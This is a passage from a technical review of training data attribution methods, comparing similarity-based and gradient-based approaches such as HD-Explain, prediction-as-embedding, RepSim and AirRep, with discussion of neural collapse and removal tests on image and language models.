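The choice of layer also changes what counts as similar. For one test photograph of a blue automobile, the first three layers returned images with similar colours and textures, whatever their structure. Layers 7, 9 and 14 returned cars with a similar bonnet and headlights. In layers 18 to 20, some of the lower-ranked images shared only general features with the test car, such as wheels. This suggests that neighbours become less specific in the deepest layers, but the evidence comes from only one photograph.

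### Gradients of the output

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* avoids the choice of layer by using gradients of the network's output. For a network with a single output $h(x)$, Charpiat and colleagues define the similarity of $x$ to $x'$ as

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta h(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta h(x')}{\lVert\nabla_\theta h(x)\rVert^2}.$$

If we change the output for $x$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ while moving the parameters as little as possible, the output for $x'$ changes by $\epsilon$ times this similarity. At a similarity of 1, both outputs change by the same amount, and at 0 we can change one without affecting the other. Dividing the inner product of the two output gradients by both of their lengths gives a symmetric version, the cosine of the gradients.

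Charpiat and colleagues avoid gradients of the loss because these also depend on the training criterion and the labels. They argue that if some labels are wrong, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output points in random directions at the end of training. This gradient is the residual, which lets badly fitted examples dominate, and their measure leaves it out.

The output gradient contains every activation in the network, weighted by its effect on the output. The measure therefore combines all the layers using weights from the network, whereas EBE-DNN users have to try layers one at a time. Charpiat and colleagues also prove that, in ordinary networks that end in a linear layer, two inputs whose gradients have a cosine of 1 must have the same output.

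With several classes, the similarity becomes a matrix with one row and one column per class, which they normalise and reduce to the average of its diagonal. In the last layer this simplifies. The gradient of one class score with respect to $W$ has the representation $f$ in that class's row and zeros elsewhere, so the average is

$$\cos(f_i,f_t).$$

Ranking by the cosine of the representations is therefore the same as using this measure in the last layer alone.

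Using all the layers takes far more storage. *Neural Random Projection* points out that each input needs a vector whose length is the number of parameters times the number of outputs. For a ten-class ResNet-18, that is 110 million numbers per image, or 22 TB for CIFAR-10. Charpiat and colleagues suggest using a single output, the labelled class against all the others, when comparing images of the same class.

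Seldon credits its similarity measures to Charpiat and colleagues but computes them from gradients of the loss, which reintroduces the residual. Its dot-product option gives the same ranking as TracIn computed from only the final checkpoint.

### HD-Explain

Sarvmaili and colleagues, who presented HD-Explain at ICLR 2025, object to tracing influence through the parameters at all, arguing that one example's contribution can hardly be isolated without approximations or access to the training run. They also criticise the usual methods as too coarse, since the repeated lists appeared with brain scans and ovarian tissue images as well as CIFAR-10.

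HD-Explain is based on the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which measures how badly a set of points fits a probability distribution. The discrepancy is an average of values for pairs of points, and HD-Explain uses the value for a test input and a training example as the score. Let $a$ and $b$ each stand for an input together with its label, which for a test input is the predicted one. The score is

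$$\operatorname{tr}(\nabla_a\nabla_b K)+K\,s_a^{\top}s_b+(\nabla_a K)^{\top}s_b+(\nabla_b K)^{\top}s_a.$$

Here $K(a,b)$ is an ordinary measure of similarity between raw inputs and labels, usually one that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. The vector $s$ contains the slope of the label's log-probability with respect to each input value, followed by the class probabilities. The first term mostly reflects raw similarity. The second is large when the raw data are similar and the network also responds similarly to both inputs. The last two compare the direction in which $K$ changes to the network's response.

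A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and ten class probabilities, so HD-Explain stores 3,082 numbers for each training image instead of a gradient with 11 million. It can therefore use a whole ResNet-18 instead of only the last layer.

In the test with noisy copies of training images, Sarvmaili and colleagues found that HD-Explain returned the original more than 80% of the time, compared with at most 10% for last-layer influence functions, TracIn and representer points. It also returned many more distinct training images.

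The noise test favours HD-Explain, because a search for the nearest raw pixels would also find the original easily. Sarvmaili and colleagues don't include such a search in their comparison. When they flipped the images horizontally instead of adding noise, the pixels no longer matched and HD-Explain did worse. Another choice of $K$ recovered part of the lost performance.

The formula shows why pixels matter so much. By the chain rule, the input slopes in $s$ are the residual multiplied by the slopes of the class scores. If the network is confident about both images, the residuals and therefore the input slopes are close to zero. The score then depends mainly on raw similarity and the dot product of the two predictions, which is close to 1 for images of the same class and close to 0 for others. For these pairs, HD-Explain does little more than compare pixels within a class. For badly fitted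 images the slopes can be large, so this method doesn't remove the residual either, although $K$ reduces the weight of distant images.

The results for a second version, HD-Explain\*, are more convincing because it works in the last layer, like the three methods it was compared with. It also found the original image more than 80% of the time and was less affected by flipping. At least for near-copies, the last layer still contains enough detail to identify the image, but the gradient scores don't use it.

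### Prediction-as-embedding

Amin and Khanna propose comparing only the predictions. Their method, prediction-as-embedding, represents each example by its vector of class probabilities $p$ and returns the training examples with the closest vectors. They describe it as a faithful account of how the model represents an example. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, requires no access to the architecture or gradients, and needs by far the least storage.

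| What the method compares | Numbers per CIFAR-10 image | Total for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Output gradients of all ten classes, ResNet-18 | 110,000,000 | 22 TB |
| Input slopes and class probabilities (HD-Explain) | 3,082 | 616 MB |
| Last-layer representations, ResNet-18 | 512 | 102 MB |
| Class probabilities | 10 | 2 MB |

Amin and Khanna evaluate the method by running the same class and subclass tests on CIFAR-10B, a version of CIFAR-10 with two labels, vehicle and not a vehicle. They conclude that comparing predictions is often good enough. They also compare lists of training images for a correctly predicted test image, an incorrectly predicted one and a mislabelled one, but a few chosen examples cannot show how the method performs in general.

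This method is harder to use with two classes, because their probabilities add up to one and a single number therefore describes the whole prediction. If the network gives a frog and a horse the same 97% probability of not being a vehicle, both get the same list of neighbours. The network has a similar level of confidence in its predictions for the neighbours and the test image, but the images may have no visual features in common.

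This matters little in the class test. The closest predictions nearly always fall on the same side of 0.5 as the test image's, and a well-trained network gives nearly all its training images the right label. The subclass test is harder, because CIFAR-10 contains four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. If confidence is unrelated to the kind, the closest training image matches a vehicle one time in four and an animal one time in six, and the average over the ten equally common kinds is

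$$0.4\times\tfrac14+0.6\times\tfrac16=0.2.$$

A class-level ranking would get the same score. In practice the network will be more confident about some kinds than others, so the result could be somewhat better than 0.2.

Counting different examples wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because the lists could all differ and still contain no information about the individual images. Suppose 20,000 training vehicles have probabilities between 0.999 and 1. Their average spacing is 0.00000005, so a tiny change in a test image's confidence would produce an entirely new list.

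### When training predictions are too confident

A network also tends to be much more confident about training images than about test images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained image classifiers until the training loss was below 0.00001. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so their losses add up to less than 0.5. An image whose label gets a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, so at most four training images can have a label probability of 0.9 or less.

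Suppose this network is only 70% sure about a test image. Those few training images are the only ones with roughly similar confidence, so they would be the main candidates for first place on its list and on the list for every other uncertain test image. They are also the training images that the network fits worst, so prediction-as-embedding can bring back the examples that dropping the residual was meant to remove. Most networks train for less time and would have more uncertain training images, but the same tendency should exist whenever training confidence is much higher than test confidence.

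More classes help when the network is uncertain. If a test antelope has the probabilities 0.6 for antelope, 0.35 for deer and 0.05 for zebra, training photographs with similar probabilities show which other cases are borderline between antelope and deer for the network, which could help in investigating an error. When the network gives antelope 99.9%, the other probabilities are all close to zero, and the list of similar training photographs provides little information about the test photograph.

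Charpiat and colleagues considered comparing outputs before defining their own measure, but rejected the idea as "not very informative" because the same output can arise for different reasons. Their objection concerned a single output, so it applies most directly to two-class problems like CIFAR-10B.

### Neural collapse

Representations contain many more numbers than predictions, but they can also lose the differences within a class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training data. Across seven image datasets and three types of network, they found four related changes, which they call neural collapse:

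- The representations of each class move towards their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles. With ten classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/9.
- The rows of the last layer's matrix $W$ line up with the class means.
- The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

If collapse were complete, every antelope photograph in the training set would have the same representation, so they would all be equally similar to any given test photograph. Similarity could not rank them, and a last-layer gradient score would rank them only by residual.

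Before collapse is complete, the choice of similarity measure matters. Suppose the antelope mean is $(10,\,0)$ and three training photographs, P, Q and R, are close to it. The table compares them with two test photographs, at $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(10,\,-0.1)$.

| Training photograph | Representation | Dot product, test 1 | Dot product, test 2 | Distance, test 1 | Distance, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
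| P | (10.1, 0) | 101.00 | 101.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Q | (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 99.99 | 0 | 0.20 |
| R | (10, −0.1) | 99.99 | 100.01 | 0.20 | 0 |

The dot product ranks P first for both test photographs because P extends furthest along the direction that all antelopes share. Distance ranks Q first for test 1 and R first for test 2, as cosine similarity would. If all the photographs moved ten times closer to the mean, the order by distance would stay the same. Collapse can therefore give the dot product a class-level ranking while distance and cosine similarity still distinguish the individual photographs.

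### How complete is collapse?

Papyan and colleagues found that variation within classes, relative to variation between them, kept falling well after training error reached zero. The extra training improved test accuracy by a median of only 0.35 percentage points, and some networks became less accurate. Stopping near zero training error would therefore usually lose little accuracy and keep more of the differences within a class.

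Hui and colleagues repeated the measurements and found collapse to be less universal. Variation among training images did not always approach zero, for example on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (another set of object photographs). Test images did not collapse in any of their experiments.

Even though a similarity score contains no residual, it may still rank the same unusual training photograph first for many test photographs when the training and test images differ. If the training antelopes lie in a tight cluster and a test antelope lies well outside it, the nearest training photograph is the one that extends furthest from the cluster towards the test photograph. A single outlying training photograph could therefore be the nearest to many test antelopes.

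Hui and colleagues also describe the worst case, in which a network learns to separate two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes and its test representations collapse to two points. No classifier using those representations could identify the original class more than 20% of the time, and no similarity measure could score above 0.2 on the subclass test.

Experiments suggest that real networks stay far from this limit. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The representations formed five clusters, as collapse predicts, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

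To measure how much information remained, Yang and colleagues split each large cluster in two without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten clusters. It recognised the original classes in the test set with over 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The small differences left after apparent collapse therefore still reflected what was in the pictures.

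The 93% is much more encouraging than the subclass result of 0.33 that Hanawa and colleagues obtained with last-layer cosines on a small CIFAR-10 network. Part of the gap arises because Yang and colleagues had only two original classes to separate within each label, while Hanawa and colleagues had about five. The networks also differed, and a trained classifier can use differences that a cosine gives little weight. Telling dogs from airplanes is easier than finding the training dog that most resembles a particular test dog, so the 93% does not establish that the rankings are specific to each instance.

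Yang and colleagues also randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two and trained on the resulting 20 labels. The representations first formed ten clusters that matched the real classes, and later separated into 20 that matched the arbitrary labels. Similarity from an earlier checkpoint may therefore reflect the content of the images better, but it would not describe the finished network.

### Do earlier layers avoid it?

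Collapse also occurs in earlier layers, but it is weaker there. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured it throughout a fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 on five image datasets. Variation within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the class means kept moving apart up to the last layer. On CIFAR-100, training did not noticeably reduce variation within classes in any layer.

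If most of the reduction happens in the early layers, moving back one or two layers from the last would do little to restore differences within a class. The automobile example fits poorly with this, because the neighbours still shared detailed features with the test car in layer 14 of a ResNet-18 and became general only in the last few layers. But Dong and colleagues looked at only one photograph across the layers, and Parker and colleagues trained with squared error, which tends to produce stronger collapse than the usual logarithmic loss.

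The two observations may also be compatible, because the amount of variation does not reliably predict the ranking. As with photographs P, Q and R, a class can shrink to a tenth of its size without changing the order of the neighbours. The lists become less specific only if the differences between individual images shrink faster than other variation, or if noise hides them. To find out whether either happens, researchers would have to run the subclass test and count the different neighbours in each layer.

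Later work agrees on the general direction. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes variation within classes as falling from layer to layer, relative to variation between them. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) also describes collapse as weaker in intermediate layers. It builds connectomes, which map the connections for each class and layer, and finds that they become more variable within a class during the same late phase of training. Some differences between images of a class may therefore persist in how the network processes them, even as their final representations become more similar. A measure that uses all the layers, such as Charpiat's, might detect these differences, but *Topological Neural Collapse* does not test attribution.

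## Do the similar examples affect the prediction?

Suppose a training set contains 100 near-copies of a test photograph of an antelope. A similarity-based method ranks all of them at the top. The copies affect the prediction as a group, but deleting any one hardly changes it because the other 99 remain. A training example can therefore be very similar to the test input and have almost no leave-one-out effect, so researchers have to test separately whether the similar examples affect the prediction.

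### The effect of near-copies

A small calculation shows how large the gap can be. Take a linear model with one weight $w$, trained on $m$ copies of the same input, each with the target 1. If training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of $w^2$, the prediction for that input is

$$w=\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

Deleting one of the 100 copies lowers the prediction from 0.9901 to 0.9900, and deleting all of them lowers it to 0. The 100 leave-one-out effects add up to about 0.01, or 1% of the effect of deleting all the copies together.

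Influence functions also give each copy a tiny score, because the model misses the target by only 0.01, which makes the gradients small. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that an influence score for squared error implicitly compares the real training set with one whose targets equal the model's own predictions. An example that the model fits perfectly has the same target in both sets, so its score is zero however much the model learned from it. TracIn includes gradients from earlier in training, so it can still give near-copies high scores.

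A near-duplicate can have a large effect if nothing else in the training set can replace it. In Feldman and Zhang's study, for example, the strongest pairs were often near-duplicates.

### Removing groups of examples

Removing one training example has such a small effect that variation between random seeds can hide it, although *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) finds that the effect becomes visible after averaging over many seeds. *LoRIF* reports a correlation of 0.36 between LoGRA's scores and leave-one-out effects measured with 50 seeds. Most studies remove groups of examples rather than single ones.

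In top-$k$ removal, researchers rank the training examples for a test input, delete the $k$ highest, retrain, and measure how much the prediction changes. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes a variant that counts how many deletions it takes to flip the predicted class. The result can depend on $k$. In the example above, deleting 50 copies lowers the prediction by only 0.01, so a perfect list of the copies would look useless at $k=50$ and excellent at $k=100$.

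The linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) credits to Park and colleagues, tests whether the summed attribution scores of a random subset of the training data predict the output of a model trained on that subset. The sum assumes that the effects of training examples add up, which is not true of near-copies. A random half of a large training set will usually contain between 40 and 60 of the 100 copies, and the prediction then stays between 0.976 and 0.984. Finding the copies therefore improves a method's score little, although removing all of them would destroy the prediction. The two tests can disagree about the same method without either being wrong.

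Neither test can distinguish an instance-level list from a class-level one, because removing the same 500 typical antelopes could lower the antelope probability for every test antelope. To show that a list is specific to one test input, researchers need to compare the effect on that input with the effect on other inputs of the same class.

### Removal tests on text and image classifiers

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a top-$k$ test on BERT classifiers for film-review sentences (SST-2) and sentence pairs (MNLI). They deleted the top 50 or 500 training examples for each of 50 test inputs, using gradients from the last layer only. The table shows the average change in the probability of the class the model originally predicted.

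| How they chose the examples | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Cosine of representations | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Dot product of representations | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence functions | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
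| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |
| Normalised influence functions | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

Removing 500 similar examples clearly changed the predictions, by about as much as removing 500 examples chosen by gradients. On MNLI, similarity did better when 50 examples were removed, while the gradient dot product and influence functions did better with 500. On SST-2, several of the differences after removing 50 examples are too small to distinguish from the effect of random removal, which has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

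Random removal is also a weak comparison. The chosen examples probably come mostly from the predicted class, so deleting them changes the balance between the classes. The MNLI model had 10,000 training examples in three classes, so 500 would be about 15% of one class. Deleting 500 random examples of the predicted class would show how much of the drop comes from the change in class balance alone.

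The class may matter. Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that the same high-loss examples tended to dominate the influence rankings for different test inputs, while similarity gave more varied lists. Yet on SST-2, removing 500 examples had almost the same effect with either method, so producing a separate list for each input doesn't improve a method's result on this test.

Another of their experiments used a known shortcut. A model trained on MNLI may predict that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. For test pairs that BERT misclassified in this way, the researchers measured the word overlap within each of the top-ranked training pairs. The average overlap was 0.56 for the cosine of representations, 0.55 for the gradient cosine and 0.43 for influence functions, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. Cosine similarity from sentence-BERT, which was not fine-tuned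 on the task, gave 0.38. The classifier's own representation therefore seems to have learned the shortcut, and similarity in that representation helped to reveal it.

The evidence from images is weaker. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021), Yadav and Chaudhuri removed a test image's nearest neighbours in the last layer and retrained. The loss and predictions changed, but the changes showed no trend with the number of neighbours removed. If the neighbours jointly supported the prediction, removing more of them should have a larger effect. Predictions were more stable on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because a handwritten digit has many close substitutes. Influence functions behaved much like nearest neighbours, but Yadav and Chaudhuri attribute this to computing influence on only a subsample of the training set.

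### RepSim and the right class

RepSim measures the similarity of two texts by comparing a language model's final-layer hidden states at the last token of each. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested it on seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

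The next table shows how often the top training example was of the right kind. It compares RepSim with the best of three gradient methods: the dot product and two approximations of influence functions.

| What the top example had to match | Llama-2, best gradient method | Llama-2, RepSim | Mistral, best gradient method | Mistral, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content (20 of 250 examples) | 7.3% | 97.7% | 21.2% | 96.0% |
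| One of five emotions | 33.2% | 88.5% | 43.8% | 92.2% |
| One of ten grammatical changes | 39.0% | 100% | 54.1% | 100% |
| One of ten kinds of arithmetic | 99.0% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| One of five hidden triggers | 42.6% | 100% | 20.0% | 95.7% |

RepSim leads by a large margin, but a method can do well on these tasks, as on the identical class test, by retrieving examples from the right class. Li and colleagues also measure coverage, the share of correct examples among the top $c$, where $c$ is the number of training examples in the class. A method that returned the same list of examples for every test input in a class could get a perfect score on coverage too. The results therefore show that the gradient methods often failed to find even the right class, but they don't show that RepSim found the right instance.

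RepSim also has limited coverage. With Mistral and 20 harmful examples among 250, its top-ranked example was harmful 96% of the time, but only 16% of its top 20 were harmful.

To check whether the chosen examples were influential, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method selected. RepSim's selections gave higher accuracy on emotions and grammar, and about the same on arithmetic. This shows that the examples are useful for training, but not that removing them would change a particular answer. Repetition could also explain part of the result, because a method that selects the same examples for many inputs provides fewer distinct examples to train on.

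Li and colleagues suggest several reasons why influence functions fail. One is that the Hessian $H$ of a fine-tuned language model has low rank, so the damped inverse $(H+\mu I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\mu$ and barely corrects the gradients. But low rank alone doesn't guarantee this. In the few directions with curvature, the inverse differs greatly from $I/\mu$ unless the curvature is small compared with $\mu$, and the gradients may lie mainly in those directions.

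They also observe that fine-tuning on harmful and on benign data moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13, although the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to 91% in one case and stayed below 1% in the other. They conclude that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. But an influence score depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size, so equal distances don't show that it would fail to detect the difference in behaviour.

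### AirRep

A method that finds training examples of the right class may still predict the effect of retraining poorly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* that similarity between last-layer hidden states had an average linear datamodeling score of only 0.04 on a small language model. Their method, AirRep, is as fast as comparing hidden states but uses a representation trained to predict the effects of training data.

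To make the training labels, Sun and colleagues took 100,000 training examples and drew 100 random subsets of 1,000. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on each subset and measured its loss on 10,000 other examples. They repeated this with new samples until they had results for 10,000 subsets.

AirRep starts from GTE-Small, a general text encoder with 30 million parameters, which turns each text into a vector $e$ of 384 numbers. It scores a subset $S$ for a test input by

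$$\sum_{z_i\in S}\omega_i\,e_i^{\top}e_t,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{\exp|e_i^{\top}e_t|}{\sum_{z_j\in S}\exp|e_j^{\top}e_t|}.$$

The weights $\omega_i$ let a few closely related examples count for more than many unrelated ones. Training compares two subsets at a time and adjusts the encoder to give the higher score to the subset that produced the lower loss. It ignores pairs with nearly equal losses, because the difference could be due to random variation.

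The table gives linear datamodeling scores on four collections of instructions and responses. Some of AirRep's training data also came from FLAN, but Sun and colleagues excluded all the test examples from the training data.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden states | 896 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
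| GTE-Small without further training | 384 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| LESS | 8,196 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LoGRA | 18,432 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

AirRep's advantage over LoGRA appears almost entirely on Alpaca and SafeRLHF. It is partly due to the weights $\omega_i$, which matter for scoring groups but not for ranking single examples by their similarity to the test input. Without the weights, AirRep averaged 0.20, close to LoGRA's 0.18. AirRep is therefore probably about as accurate as a good gradient method for explaining a single prediction, and it uses much less storage.

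These results show that similarity can predict the effects of training data when the representation is trained for that purpose. However, the encoder reads only the text, so it ranks examples the same way for every language model, including an untrained one. AirRep would therefore fail the model randomisation test unless it were retrained for each model. Sun and colleagues used one encoder for models of up to seven billion parameters and got results comparable to those of the best gradient methods, but a shared encoder can't explain why two models answer the same question differently.

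Once trained, AirRep needs about one-eightieth as much computation as LoGRA. Its preparation takes more computation than LoGRA's, so Sun and colleagues calculated how many examples AirRep must process to make up the difference. They used a version of AirRep that needs less computation and slightly outperforms a small version of LoGRA. Both methods need 5.6 GPU-hours in total to process 475,000 examples. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep can process over 100 million examples and LoGRA about two million.

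### Facts with known sources

Attribution methods can also be tested on invented facts, because a model can only get the correct answer from the training documents that state them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tunes a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on such facts, for example that a made-up function always returns a certain value. If $N$ documents state a fact, a method should rank them above all the others, and its recall is the share of them it places in the top $N$.

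Stating each fact in more documents creates the near-copy problem in a real language model. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall for the made-up functions fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC influence functions. RepSim did poorly throughout. BM25, a keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare shared words, did well because the function names were distinctive.

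Format may help explain why RepSim did so much better in the tests by Li and colleagues. The questions about invented facts use wording absent from the training documents, whereas texts with the same kind of grammar task or trigger are likely to look alike. Gradients can also follow format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, the gradients of different benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine of about 0.4 after a correction for noise. The cosine was near zero when the same benchmark appeared in two different formats.

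The gradient methods improved greatly after a change to the loss. If the model gives the correct token the probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The factor $1-p$ is the size of the residual for the correct token. At $p=0.99$, this factor removes 99% of the gradient, even if the token states the fact we want to trace. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* therefore uses the gradient on the right, which leaves the factor out. In a test with 50 documents per fact, leaving it out raised the recall of the gradient dot product from 0.01 to 0.35. Then counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall to 1.00.

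The new loss also helped in a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of factual questions. After the researchers deleted the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained, accuracy fell by 40% with the new loss and by 8% with TRAK's usual loss. With the ten-token rule as well, the drop grew from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

This is compatible with Koh and Liang's finding that leaving out the training residual gives high scores to images with almost no influence, because they were estimating the effects of single deletions, for which the residual is informative. The documents that state a repeated fact are more like the 100 near-copies, because each has a small residual and little effect alone, but the answer depends on them together. Ignoring the size of the residual can therefore make a score better at predicting the effect of removing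 a group, even if it makes the score worse at predicting the effect of a single deletion.

Users who only want to find related training text don't need to make causal claims. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training examples that a model represents most similarly to its output, and states that this does not show influence. The retrieved text may help a user check an answer even if the model would have given the same answer without training on it.

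### Agreement between the families

In language models, similarity and gradient methods generally rank training examples differently, so similarity is not a useful first filter for the more demanding gradient methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to eight billion parameters. Rankings from gradients and from text embeddings had almost no correlation, less than Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found on BERT.

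Schoenegger and Roth also used the difference between two documents' scores under one method to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods were from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 0.65 only between text embeddings and word overlap.

Some gradient methods predicted each other well even though their rankings had almost no average correlation. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that two methods can agree on the relative importance of individual examples without agreeing on the whole ranking. But their predictor has only one adjustable weight for each test input, so it can only keep or reverse the other method's order. Its accuracy is therefore about

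$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2},$$

where $\tau$, Kendall's correlation, is the share of pairs that the two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.5 or −0.5. If the average is still close to zero, the methods must agree in some cases and reverse each other's rankings in others. A user who relied on one as a substitute for the other would sometimes get the list upside down.

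The comparison doesn't establish which family is more accurate, and that may depend on the task. *DATE-LM* (2025), which tests methods on choosing training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts, found that no method was best at all three. Simple baselines were sometimes good enough.

### When class-level scores help

Averaging influence scores by class can make them more useful for finding wrong labels. The method by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, keeps each example's lowest class average. Suppose photograph C, the deer labelled antelope, has an average score of 0.27 on clean antelopes, −0.81 on clean deer and 0 on clean zebras. Its overall average is only −0.18, but its lowest class average is −0.81, which is a much clearer sign of a wrong label.

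Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging by class improved the other gradient scores they tested, but not the gradient cosine. Normalising prevents a few reference examples with long gradients from dominating the average, but it also discards the length of the training example's gradient, which is a sign of a wrong label. They suggest normalising only the reference gradients. To explain a prediction, we would want to normalise only the training gradients, since the length of the test gradient can't affect the ranking.

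In *Towards Dys-XAI*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain a model that rates the severity of dysarthria, a motor speech disorder. The model is a single linear layer that classifies recordings as typical, mild, moderate or severe. For each training recording, Wu and colleagues add up gradient dot products over 30 checkpoints, then average the resulting scores over all the test recordings in one severity class.

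When they removed the top 20% of training recordings for the moderate level and retrained, accuracy on moderate test recordings fell from 36.8% to 0.3%. Removing recordings at random changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, but random removal is a weak comparison, as in the BERT tests. Moderate training recordings had by far the most positive average influence on moderate test recordings, so the top 20% may have included most of them. A model trained on few moderate examples would naturally stop predicting that level.

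Removing the lowest-scoring 20% instead raised accuracy on moderate recordings to 47.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to removing noisy or mislabelled data. However, they calculated the scores using the same test recordings they used to measure accuracy, so the improvement might not extend to new speakers.

Many of the severe test recordings had almost the same five training recordings at the top of their lists. The researchers listened to these and found that several were silent, even though an earlier step should have removed silence. The model may have learned to associate silence with severe dysarthria. A clinician would learn little about a particular patient from such a list, but someone maintaining the dataset would know which files to check.

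### Evidence for each purpose

The table sets out the main evidence for each family by purpose.

| Purpose | Sensitivity-based methods | Similarity-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one error | Last-layer lists often repeat. In the experiments by Yeh and colleagues, removing opponents chosen from BERT's word embeddings corrected far more borderline errors than removing those chosen from the last layer. | Lists are more varied, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that they helped to reveal a word-overlap shortcut. Evidence that removing the listed examples corrects errors is lacking. |
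| Find bad labels | Strong evidence, even from the last layer. Large residuals help, and Nguyen and colleagues improved results further by averaging within classes. | Similarity ignores the label, so it can't find wrong labels unless we also compare the labels of neighbours. Li and colleagues did find harmful training texts by starting from a harmful output. |
| Predict the effect of removal | Moderate evidence for groups when the method includes curvature, but weak evidence for single examples in deep networks. | About as good as gradients in removal tests on BERT. Hidden states predict retraining poorly in language models, but Sun and colleagues got better results by training the representation. |
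| Trace a source | Recall falls when many documents state the same fact. Removing the residual's size from the gradient helps considerably. | RepSim does poorly when the question and source differ in format. Keyword search does well when they share distinctive words. |
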